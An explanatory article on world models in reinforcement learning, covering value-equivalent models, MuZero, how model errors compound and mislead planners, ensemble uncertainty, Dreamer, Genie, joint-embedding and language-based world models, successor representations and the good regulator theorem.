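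The 2021 paper simplifies the choice of functions by using only true value functions. A model is *properly value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value. If the set contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. But Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee, because that policy may be the only best one, and the model may give it too low a value. In the corridor, a designer can safely leave out policies that depend on the wallpaper, since none of them beats walking straight to the exit, but designers rarely know this in advance.

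### What happens when the goal changes

Now suppose the robot's task is to find a blue room. It earns 10 points if it stops in a blue room and nothing if it stops in a red one, and it loses a point for each minute it waits. It should stop if the room is blue and wait if the room is red. The value x of a red room then satisfies x = −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5x, so x = 8. The robot starts in a red room half the time, so it can average 9 points.

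A model without the color can't distinguish the two cases. Even with the correct average rewards for the new task, it predicts an average of 5 points for stopping at once and 4 for waiting a minute before stopping. The robot therefore always stops at once and averages 5. More computation doesn't help, because the model has no state that represents "blue".

The delivery robot could adapt to the twelve-minute rule on the first morning because its model still contained the travel times. Model-based agents have this advantage only when the model has kept the information that the new reward depends on. If training discards everything that doesn't affect the current reward, the agent may need a new model when the reward changes.

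### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced the best-known system of this kind, DeepMind's MuZero. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched through future positions with a simulator that knew the rules. MuZero gets no simulator and learns a model from play instead. It has three networks:

- The *representation network* turns recent observations into a latent state, s⁰. In Go these are the last eight board positions, and in Atari video games the last 32 frames and actions.
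- The *dynamics network* takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction network* takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

MuZero combines them in a tree search. The current latent state is the root, each branch is an action, and each further node is an imagined latent state. One simulation has three stages:

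1. **Select.** Starting from the root, MuZero follows the most promising action at each node until it reaches an action it hasn't tried there.
2. **Expand.** The dynamics network predicts that action's reward and next state, and the prediction network supplies the new state's value and policy.
3. **Back up.** MuZero adds the rewards along the path to the new state's value, with discounting, and uses the total to update the average score of every action on the path.

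In the first stage, the most promising action is the one with the highest value of

Q + P × c × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the action's average score so far, P is the probability that the policy gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often the search has tried all the actions at that node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. Suppose one move has an average score of 0.60, a probability of 0.7 and 80 tries, and another has 0.55, 0.3 and 19. Their totals are about 0.71 and 0.74, so the search tries the second move next, although its average is lower. The formula favors moves that score well, moves that the policy considers likely, and moves that the search has neglected.

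MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one at the root.

To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first situation and runs the model forward five steps using the actions that were really taken. It then minimizes

Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting state and the five predicted ones, and each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The reward prediction r should match the real reward u, and the value prediction v should match z. In a board game, z is the final result, while in Atari it is the sum of the next several rewards plus the value from a later search, all discounted. The policy prediction p should match π, the proportions in which the search tried each action. The last term keeps the network's weights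 θ small, and its c is a constant unrelated to the one in the search formula.

None of these terms compares a predicted observation with a real one. The latent states don't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, or to correspond to real positions at all. MuZero learns which moves are legal only for the actual position, so an imagined game can include illegal moves or continue after checkmate. The networks learn to give moves that never occur little probability, and to keep predicting the same result once a game is over. (How far people can decode these imagined states is a separate question, taken up later.)

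MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system, a model-free one. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. MuZero still played Atari well when it followed its policy without any real search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate than the Go model.

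### Random outcomes

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so it predicts a single next state for each action, but this can be enough even in a random environment. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under continuity conditions, there is always a deterministic latent model that predicts the correct expected value one step ahead. For the delivery robot's alley, such a model could predict a latent state worth 12.4 points that represents neither a clear alley nor a blocked one. This value is correct because the model averages the values themselves, whereas predicting the average travel time gave the wrong value under the twelve-minute rule.

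The same kind of training can go wrong with a model that draws its predictions at random. Suppose a model of the alley predicts a van with probability p, and training compares the value of a randomly drawn prediction with the value of a real trip. Apart from a constant, the average squared error is the squared gap between the two mean values plus the variance of the model's own predictions:

| Predicted chance of a van | Squared gap in mean value | Variance of predictions | Total |
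|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0 | 30.24 | 30.24 |
| 0 | 12.96 | 0 | 12.96 |

The correct model has the higher error, so training would favor a model in which the alley is always clear and worth 16 points. If the ring road took seven minutes instead of ten, it would be worth 13 points, and the robot would wrongly choose the alley.

Voelcker and colleagues fix this by drawing several predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the error. A second flaw, which is harder to remove, is that MuZero's loss also adjusts the value function and can pull the values of a clear and a blocked alley together because both follow from the same action. *λ-models* (2023) had already found that MuZero's joint training is biased in random environments. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function separately, by conventional methods. In their tests, the correction clearly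 improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

### Unfamiliar plans

MuZero's training data come from its own play, so its model might be accurate only for actions it usually takes. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and Oliehoek tested this on three deterministic games. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned.

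When the agents followed their own policies, the models' predictions were nearly perfect a step or two ahead. The error grew steadily with longer rollouts, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) that the models were run forward during training. So the models were not fully value-equivalent even for the policies that had produced their training data.

He and colleagues next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy at another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training, and early models of the pole and the spacecraft were badly wrong about later, better policies. Planning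 can't improve an agent much if its model doesn't assign higher values to better policies.

To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search without MuZero's value network, so its scores depended on the model's predicted rewards. In some runs they also removed the policy's guidance, so the search initially treated all actions as equally likely. In this "free search", the learned model helped somewhat in the pole task, though far less than a perfect simulator, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When the policy guided the search, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

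The policy therefore saves time and keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. But it also makes the search less likely to find a good plan that differs greatly from what the agent already does.

These results fit MuZero's success at Go, where the policy always guided the search. They don't show that every value-equivalent model is this limited. The networks for the pole and the spacecraft were tiny, and the Breakout agents trained for 100,000 steps, compared with hundreds of millions or more in the original work. He and colleagues also left out training objectives that newer systems add, such as making a predicted latent state match the encoding of the next real observation. Such objectives could make a model more accurate for unfamiliar actions, but a model that predicts rewards well can still be wrong about what actions do.

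### How errors compound

A standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a model's values can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's reward predictions are off by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T in total. Then for any policy,

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γε_T ÷ 2(1 − γ)²

where V is the true value and V̂ is the model's. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong states, so ε_T = 0.02 means that it misplaces 1% at each step. The quantity 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter. Reward errors grow in proportion to it, but transition errors grow with its square, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasizes. A wrong state affects not just one reward but all the rewards that follow.

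This bound is loose, because it allows a model to go on misplacing probability that it has already misplaced. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the share of probability that is still correct. If the model misplaces 1% per step, at least 99% is correct after one step, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred. This gives the tighter bound

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

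With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the reward predictions are perfect, the bounds are:

| Probability misplaced per step | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The tight bound cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, the agent has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. This 1% error per step lowers the estimated value of the agent's situation from 100 to about 50.

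Most models do better than this worst case because many mistakes have no lasting consequences. But an agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose up to twice the bound, since the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks.

### Why planners pick overrated plans

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that each have a true value of 0. The model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which on average is about 2.5. With 10 plans it would be about 1.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9. So with the same model, an agent that searches more plans overestimates the one it chooses by more.

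This does harm when the agent also has a good plan that the model correctly values at exactly 1. The agent will pick a worthless plan instead unless all 100 errors are below 1, which happens only about once in 32 million decisions.

Real errors are neither independent nor normally distributed, but the same selection still occurs. It occurred when Ha and Schmidhuber's controller trained inside a learned model of the game Doom.

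*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often this happens to planners that use latent world models. These planners start with a rough plan and refine it over several iterations. The study carried out the plan from every iteration, not just the last, to find problems that an earlier plan had solved but the final plan failed. In all 61 such problems that could be compared in a task called Wall, and all 21 in one called Cube, the model predicted a lower cost for the plan that failed. The search had therefore lowered the predicted cost as intended, and the fault was in the prediction. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner abandoned working plans often enough that the paper judges them to need repair.

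### Remedies and their limits

Short rollouts give errors less time to grow. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each rollout from a state the agent has actually visited, run the model for a few steps, and train the policy on the results. Many short rollouts from different points can cover a long task while each stays close to real data.

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound on the policy's real performance. Taken literally, the bound is best at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model at all. It assumes that the model's accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They measured this and found that accuracy fell more slowly in models trained on more data, which justified short rollouts. In their experiments, a method that combined short rollouts with several models learned faster than earlier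 model-based methods and ended up performing about as well as the best model-free ones.

Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, they produce a policy that ignores the future. If the delivery robot planned only one minute ahead, it would never leave the depot, because it loses points for driving and the delivery would happen after the rollout ends. Agents usually avoid this by adding an estimate of the last state's value, but that estimate can be wrong too.

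*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) examines how rollout length affects agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Most methods limit rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps. These rollouts often end in states whose values the agent was never directly trained to estimate, and it can greatly overestimate them even if the model is perfect. The paper proposes long rollouts that stop when the model becomes too uncertain. Because of discounting, the final value estimate then has less influence. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.90 after 10 steps but 0.13 after 200. Longer rollouts reduce the effect of errors in the value estimate but increase the effect of errors in the model, so the method depends on detecting when the model has become unreliable.

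**Ensembles** are the usual way to estimate that. Researchers train several models on the same task and measure how far their predictions differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Here M is the number of models, f_m is the prediction of model m, and μ is the average prediction. If three models predict that a push will move a block 9, 10 and 11 centimeters, u is about 0.7. If they predict 2, 10 and 18, the average is still 10, but u is about 43.

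**Uncertainty penalties** subtract a multiple of such a measure from the predicted reward. In the example of 100 worthless plans, suppose the agent knows their estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and subtracts three standard deviations from each. A worthless plan now beats the reliable plan, which is worth 1, only if its error is above 4, so the agent chooses the reliable plan 99.7% of the time. But the penalty can also make the agent reject good plans. An unfamiliar plan truly worth 3, with the same standard deviation, would beat the reliable one only about 16% of the time.

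The penalty also fails if the agent underestimates its uncertainty. If it believes the standard deviation is 0.3, it subtracts only 0.9 from each worthless plan and chooses the reliable plan about 5% of the time. A larger multiple would correct this if the underestimate were always the same. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which re-tests the ensemble in a robot-control system called RWM-U, makes this point but separates it from two harder problems. A model's error can build up over a rollout in a way that disagreement about single steps doesn't measure, and an ensemble can't detect some errors at all. The paper also reports that the system's code calculates a second measure of uncertainty, for randomness in the environment, but never uses it in the penalty.

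*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes how these problems can mislead a planner. It cites evidence that, in one common type of recurrent world model, long rollouts drift towards latent states that resemble the training data. The models' predictions for these states become more alike even as the rollout moves further from what would really happen. If the states also have high predicted rewards, the agent will overrate the plans that lead to them, and the penalty for disagreement between models will be smallest where the agent needs it most.

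The paper also examines ensembles whose members receive the same fixed features from a vision network and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If those features leave out a relevant fact, none of the models can use it, and they may all make the same mistake. The robot looking for a blue room would have this problem however many models it used, if they all left out the wallpaper. Every model would assign stopping a value of 5 points in both red and blue rooms, so their disagreement would be zero.

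## In what form do current systems store a possible future?

What a model leaves out depends partly on the form in which it stores its predictions. Take the delivery robot's alley, which a parked van blocks on three mornings in ten. Current systems could store that possibility in at least five forms:

| Form | The van in the alley | What training rewards | How the agent chooses | What a person can inspect |
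|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state with a decoder | A vector that decodes into an image of a van | Rebuilding images, predicting the next vector and the reward | By a policy practiced in imagined rollouts | Decoded images |
| Generated video | Frames that show a van | Frames that fit the earlier frames and actions | A separate agent or a person chooses | The video |
| Predicted embedding | A vector with no decoder | Matching the vector of the real next image | By searching for actions that end near the goal's vector | Distances between vectors |
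| Words or code | "A van blocks the alley" | Predicting text, or reproducing recorded outcomes | By comparing or following the forecasts | The text or program |
| Successor representation | The number 0.3 | Correct counts of future visits | By multiplying the counts by rewards | A table of counts |

### Latent states that decode into images

Dreamer is a line of agents that, like Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player, practice inside a learned latent space. The first three versions carry a *recurrent state* h, the running summary of the history described earlier. Oh writes the parts of such a model as follows:

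- recurrent update: h_t = H(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- encoder: z_t ~ q(z | h_t, x_t)
- dynamics: ẑ_t ~ p(z | h_t)
- decoder: x̂_t ~ p(x | h_t, z_t)

x is the camera image, z the latent state and a the action, and ~ means a random draw. The encoder and the dynamics component both produce a latent state, but only the encoder receives the current image. The dynamics component learns to match the encoder so that it can replace it in a rollout, where the images don't exist yet. The model also learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. For the delivery robot, h could hold the 9:00 sighting of the van.

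The policy practices in rollouts that start from recorded moments, and shifts towards actions that turn out better than a value network expected.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version. All of its agents in the video game Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, which no earlier algorithm had done without human recordings or a specially arranged series of easier tasks. The paper also cut off parts of the training signal to see which ones shaped the latent states. Dreamer turned out to depend mostly on rebuilding images, and much less on predicting rewards and values. (MuZero's latent states, by contrast, come from predicted rewards, values and policies alone.)

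Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced most of this machinery. Their Dreamer 4 has no recurrent summary. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, looks back over the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. A separate encoder and decoder learn first, by rebuilding video frames from which up to 90% of the patches are missing. The dynamics model then learns to remove noise. It receives a mixture of noise z₀ and the true next latent state z₁,

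z̃ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

and has to output z₁, given the past frames and actions. To imagine a frame, it starts from pure noise (τ = 0) and cleans it up in four passes, where a conventional version needed 64. Different noise can lead to different futures, so the model doesn't have to settle on the average of several outcomes. It also receives slightly noisy versions of its own earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to small mistakes in them.

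Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the real game during training. This again risks confusing what players wanted with what their actions caused. Players who set out to find diamonds find them more often than others, so a model that received the current task as an input might predict diamonds whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore let the policy read the world model's internal state but not the reverse, so the task can affect predictions only through the actions. They also train the dynamics on an even sample of the recordings, because a sample rich in successes would make the predictions too optimistic.

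Each agent played 1,000 hour-long games. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of its games. Practice in imagination helped more with the later, harder items than with the early ones.

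People also played Minecraft inside Dreamer 4 and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They could complete only 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4 still retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

With keyboard and mouse data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved 85% of the improvement that the full action data gave on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. Most of what it learned about Minecraft therefore came from the video alone, and a small amount of video labeled with actions was enough to connect that knowledge to actions.

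### Generated video

Video generators show the predicted future as video. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene from a prompt and then continue it in response to a user's controls. Genie 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024) could produce different futures from the same starting frame for different actions. Models of this kind generally learn by restoring clean video from noisy copies, so training rewards realistic continuations but doesn't directly reward useful decisions.

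Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second and keeps a record of earlier frames rather than a 3D map of the scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe its scenes as largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. In one example, trees beside a building look the same when they come back into view, and Genie 3 has to recover them from the earlier frames.

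*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Genie 3's successor on October 27, with sound, more realistic physics and steering by Google's Gemini models. The published figures for its consistency differ. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) gives up to two minutes and calls this double Genie 3's limit, although Parker-Holder and Fruchter had claimed several minutes for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that details can drift and objects can fail to persist, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. None of these figures comes with a test that would allow a comparison with Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds.

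Genie generates worlds but doesn't choose the actions taken in them. In a trial with Genie 3, DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA pursued goals in generated worlds by sending navigation commands. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goal, so it could not adjust the scene to help SIMA succeed. Genie 3 supported only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison.

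This separation is weaker in Genie 4. Gemini breaks a complex prompt into steps, monitors the scene and adjusts the steps to keep events consistent with the prompt. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini writes a plan and passes it to Genie 4 as captions as Genie 4 generates the video. This is useful for directing a scene but makes the video a less reliable test of the plan, because it could show the robot succeeding only because a caption describes success.

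### Embeddings with no picture

Both of the previous forms spend capacity on appearance. *Joint-embedding* models avoid this by predicting only a vector. An encoder turns the present image and the next one into embeddings z_t and z_{t+1}, and a predictor f tries to get from the first to the second:

loss = ‖f(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

The encoder can bring this loss to zero by outputting the same vector for every image, since the predictor then only has to repeat it. Such a model is useless, because a blocked alley and a clear one have the same embedding. Researchers call this *representation collapse*. A model that must rebuild images can't collapse completely, because a constant vector doesn't distinguish one image from another.

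Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) guards against collapse by computing the target embedding with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Training adjusts the main encoder but doesn't adjust the target to match the prediction, which removes the easiest way of making the two agree. Meta first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video without action labels, then trained a predictor that uses actions on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Zidan and colleagues count V-JEPA 2 among the systems showing that large-scale pretraining can produce simulators a robot can plan with.

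LeWorldModel (2026) trains the encoder and predictor together and adds a penalty, SIGReg, that compares the embeddings of many images with a normal distribution that has the same spread in every direction. Identical embeddings have no spread, so they receive a large penalty. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and samples 300 sequences of actions. It predicts the embedding each sequence leads to, keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal's embedding, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for 10 or 30 rounds.

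Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation World Model*, object that SIGReg imposes a fixed shape on the embeddings, which may become a restriction with more varied data. They also point out that predicting the next embedding rewards the encoder for keeping anything predictable, whether or not it matters for action. Their own system, RWM, has no forward predictor. It draws a straight line between the embeddings of the current image and the goal, and places the intermediate steps along it:

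z̃_m = (1 − α)z_t + αz_u, with α = (m − t) ÷ (u − t)

For example, if the current embedding is (0, 0) and the goal, four steps away, is (4, 2), the plan passes through (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 1.5). An *inverse dynamics model* then takes each pair of neighboring points and outputs the action that leads from one to the other. In training, the start and goal embeddings come from a recorded trip, and the loss compares the model's outputs with the actions taken on that trip. This loss also prevents collapse, because if all embeddings were identical, the model would have to output "left" for one recording and "right" for another from the same input.

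A straight line between embeddings can correspond to a path that bends through the room. If the agent has to go through a door, training has to arrange the embeddings so that points along the line produce the actions that take it through. The agent also encodes a new image after each short burst of actions and redraws the line.

Yuan and colleagues report these success rates, in percent, on four simulated tasks:

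| Method | Push a block | Move a cube | Reach with an arm | Cross two rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 85.75 |
| Current and goal embeddings straight to an action | 84.7 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.00 |
| RWM | 95.4 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 98.25 |

The figures for the other methods come from separate papers, so a gap of a few points may reflect different test conditions. The method in the middle row has no path between the two embeddings and still does far better on average than LeWorldModel, so most of RWM's lead probably doesn't depend on its path. The path seems to help mainly with pushing the block.

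RWM also doesn't fit the term "world model" well as used here. It can produce actions for reaching a given goal, but it has no component that predicts the result of a given action, so it can't compare two actions by their consequences. And because a line exists between any two embeddings, the existence of a line doesn't show that the goal can be reached.

Neither system produces an image that people can inspect. To interpret a predicted embedding, people can compare it with the embeddings of known images or train a decoder afterward. Audits of LeWorldModel have examined what such methods recover.

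### Words and programs

A language model can store a possible future as text. WebDreamer, an agent for using websites, has a language model describe what would probably happen after each promising click, then rates the descriptions and takes the click with the best rating. The descriptions are easy to read, but the extra model calls take time, and the model making the predictions may not match the policy that acts on them.

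In a *code world model*, the prediction is the output of a program. A language model writes the program from a description of the environment, tests it against recorded events and corrects the errors. For the delivery robot, a few lines would be enough: return 4 minutes if the alley is clear and 16 if it isn't. A planner can run the program thousands of times at little cost, and a person can read it, test it and find a missing rule. This suits board games and software better than pedestrians, whose behavior is hard to write down as rules. (Meta's Code World Model, from 2025, is something else, a language model trained to predict how a program's variables change as it runs.)

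In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a language model with about two billion parameters to write a forecast as part of its output before it acts. The forecast contains a short account of what will happen if the model follows its current plan, some keywords for the expected milestones, and a probability of success. They first taught the model this format late in training, but its forecasts looked plausible while having little connection to what happened next. They call this problem the *format-capability gap*.

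Their remedy starts earlier, with a large set of recorded tasks. At random points in each recording, another language model summarizes what came next and estimates the chance of success, and the researchers insert this text before the agent's next action. The agent learns to predict the text from the earlier events alone. A second stage teaches it when to write such forecasts. In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewards it when the keywords match later events and when its stated probability q is accurate:

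reward = I − (q − I)²

Here I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states a 90% chance of success gets 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. If it actually succeeds 60% of the time, it averages 0.27 by stating 90% and 0.36 by stating 60%, so it scores higher by reporting its true chance of success. The stated probability also counts towards the reward for the agent's actions, and without the correction the agent could raise that reward simply by stating a higher probability.

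The method did better than other ways of training the same model on search and mathematics tasks. But the agent forecasts only the plan it is about to follow, and the reward measures the forecast only against what happened under that plan. So good scores don't show that the agent could predict the results of the plans it rejected, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it can do full "what if" reasoning.

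### When the written state breaks down

A written forecast also needs a correct starting point. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tests how well language agents keep track of the present as it becomes more complicated. In one task, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. At each step, one call to the language model chooses an action from a written record of the current state, a second updates the record, and a third checks the action but cannot change it. A simulator holds the true state, so Song and Cai could compare the written record with it at every step.

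With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent always succeeded when it had five things to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer scan put the drop at about 14. For three other models it came at:

- Llama 3 70B: 9.8
- GPT-4o: 15.6
- GPT-4o mini: 18.9

Song and Cai conclude that stronger models hold out longer, but GPT-4o mini held out longer than the larger GPT-4o. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the thresholds are of little use for judging current systems.

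Near the threshold, across three tasks and two models, the written record had become mostly wrong before the agent's first invalid action in 71–78% of failed runs. In most of the rest, both happened at the same step, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. In the object-moving task with Haiku, the record was 84% correct three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps. This suggests the agent often chose sensible actions for a situation that no longer existed. A more direct test would be to correct the record halfway through a run and see whether the agent recovers.

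The comparison with boiling water is less convincing. Song and Cai argue that a gradual build-up of errors would make success decline smoothly, but it can also cause a steep decline. An agent that must get 40 steps right succeeds 67% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 13% of the time if each step is 95% reliable. Song and Cai also chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot study.

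### Counts of future visits

The *successor representation*, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state. For a policy π,

M(s, s') = E[Σ γᵗ × 1(s_t = s')], starting from s

where 1(s_t = s') is 1 if the agent is in s' at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. If the delivery robot always tries the alley, and there is no discounting, its table is:

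| Starting from | Visits to depot | Visits to van | Visits to door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Van | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot can learn this table without a transition function. After each move from s to s', it nudges the row for s towards one visit to s plus γ times the row for s'.

The value of a state is then a weighted sum, V(s) = Σ M(s, s') r(s'), where r(s') is the average reward for the next move from s'. This average is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × (−3) = 10.3 from the depot, 7 from the van and 0 from the door. The depot is therefore worth 10.3 + 0.3 × 7 = 12.4. The robot found the same value earlier by working backwards, but here it didn't have to simulate a trip.

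The table helps when rewards change. Under the twelve-minute rule, a robot at the van must spend three minutes taking the parcel home, so r(van) falls to −3. The depot's value becomes 10.3 + 0.3 × (−3) = 9.4, and the robot can switch to the ring road at once. The table still predicts that the robot will reach the door from the van, but this error does no harm because no reward follows from the door. Meta's Motivo (2024) uses a related, learned method to let a simulated humanoid take on new tasks without further training.

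Changes to the streets are harder to handle. If vans start blocking the alley more often, the row for every location from which the robot might reach the alley becomes wrong. An agent with a transition function can change one probability and recalculate, but this robot has to relearn the counts from new trips. The counts also apply to only one policy, so the robot needs another table to evaluate a policy of always taking the ring road. They also don't show whether two events, such as a parked van and a flooded street, tend to happen on the same mornings.

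## Must a capable agent have a world model?

The roboticist Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that an agent can do without an internal model because "the world is its own best model", and the agent can look at its surroundings when it needs information. Twenty years earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had claimed to prove the opposite, but their proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. More exact results, published since 2024, show that in simple environments an agent that can reach many different goals, each with many steps, must hold enough information to predict what its actions do. An agent with a single goal needs far less, and an agent whose goals are all one step away doesn't need to know any transition probabilities.

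Brooks's argument works well for steering. A robot that approaches a parked van can see it, and a camera image is more current than any stored map. But the delivery robot can't see the alley from the depot, and its camera can't show the result of a trip the robot hasn't taken. A follower of Brooks could reply that the robot needn't predict the trip either, since a model-free robot can choose the alley from a stored value of 12.4. The dispute is about how much an agent can do with such habits. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied to Brooks that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but that a creature without concepts eventually reaches a limit. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, grant that model-free agents have since learned a wide range of tasks, much as Brooks expected, but ask whether those agents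 have learned a model anyway.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system in which events happen at random, a regulator responds to each event with an action, and the outcome depends on both. For example, the regulator could choose a heater setting on cold and mild days, and the outcome would be the temperature of the room. They count regulation as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

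Conant and Ashby's proof has two steps. First, on any given kind of day, the best regulator never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures, because using one of them more often would make the temperature less variable. Second, if several settings lead to the same temperature, the regulator can drop all but one of them without making the temperature more variable. This leaves a rule that assigns one setting to each kind of day, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

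This is a weak sense of "model". Suppose a single heater setting keeps a cellar at 12 degrees in all weather. The simplest regulator never touches the heater, yet under the theorem it still counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem on these grounds. The theorem's definition of success is also odd, because a heater that holds a living room at a steady 5 degrees counts as a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators are just as successful without being models, although they call these "unnecessarily complex". In a discussion of *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a reader quotes the researcher John Wentworth as saying that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics.

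*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. It defines success as keeping the agent and its environment within a chosen set of good states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can then list the situations in which the agent will keep succeeding. These lists behave like beliefs in that, whenever the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its new list includes every situation that could have followed from those on the old list, given that action and reading.

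But the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and also a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so always "believes" that the door is in a position it can hold. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone who designs a regulator should start by building a model.

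### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask for much more than a list of situations. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition function P(s'|s,a) with a known limit on its error. They prove that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent, and observe what it chooses, can calculate such an estimate. The assumptions are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change.
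- The agent always knows which state it is in, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts many different goals, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.

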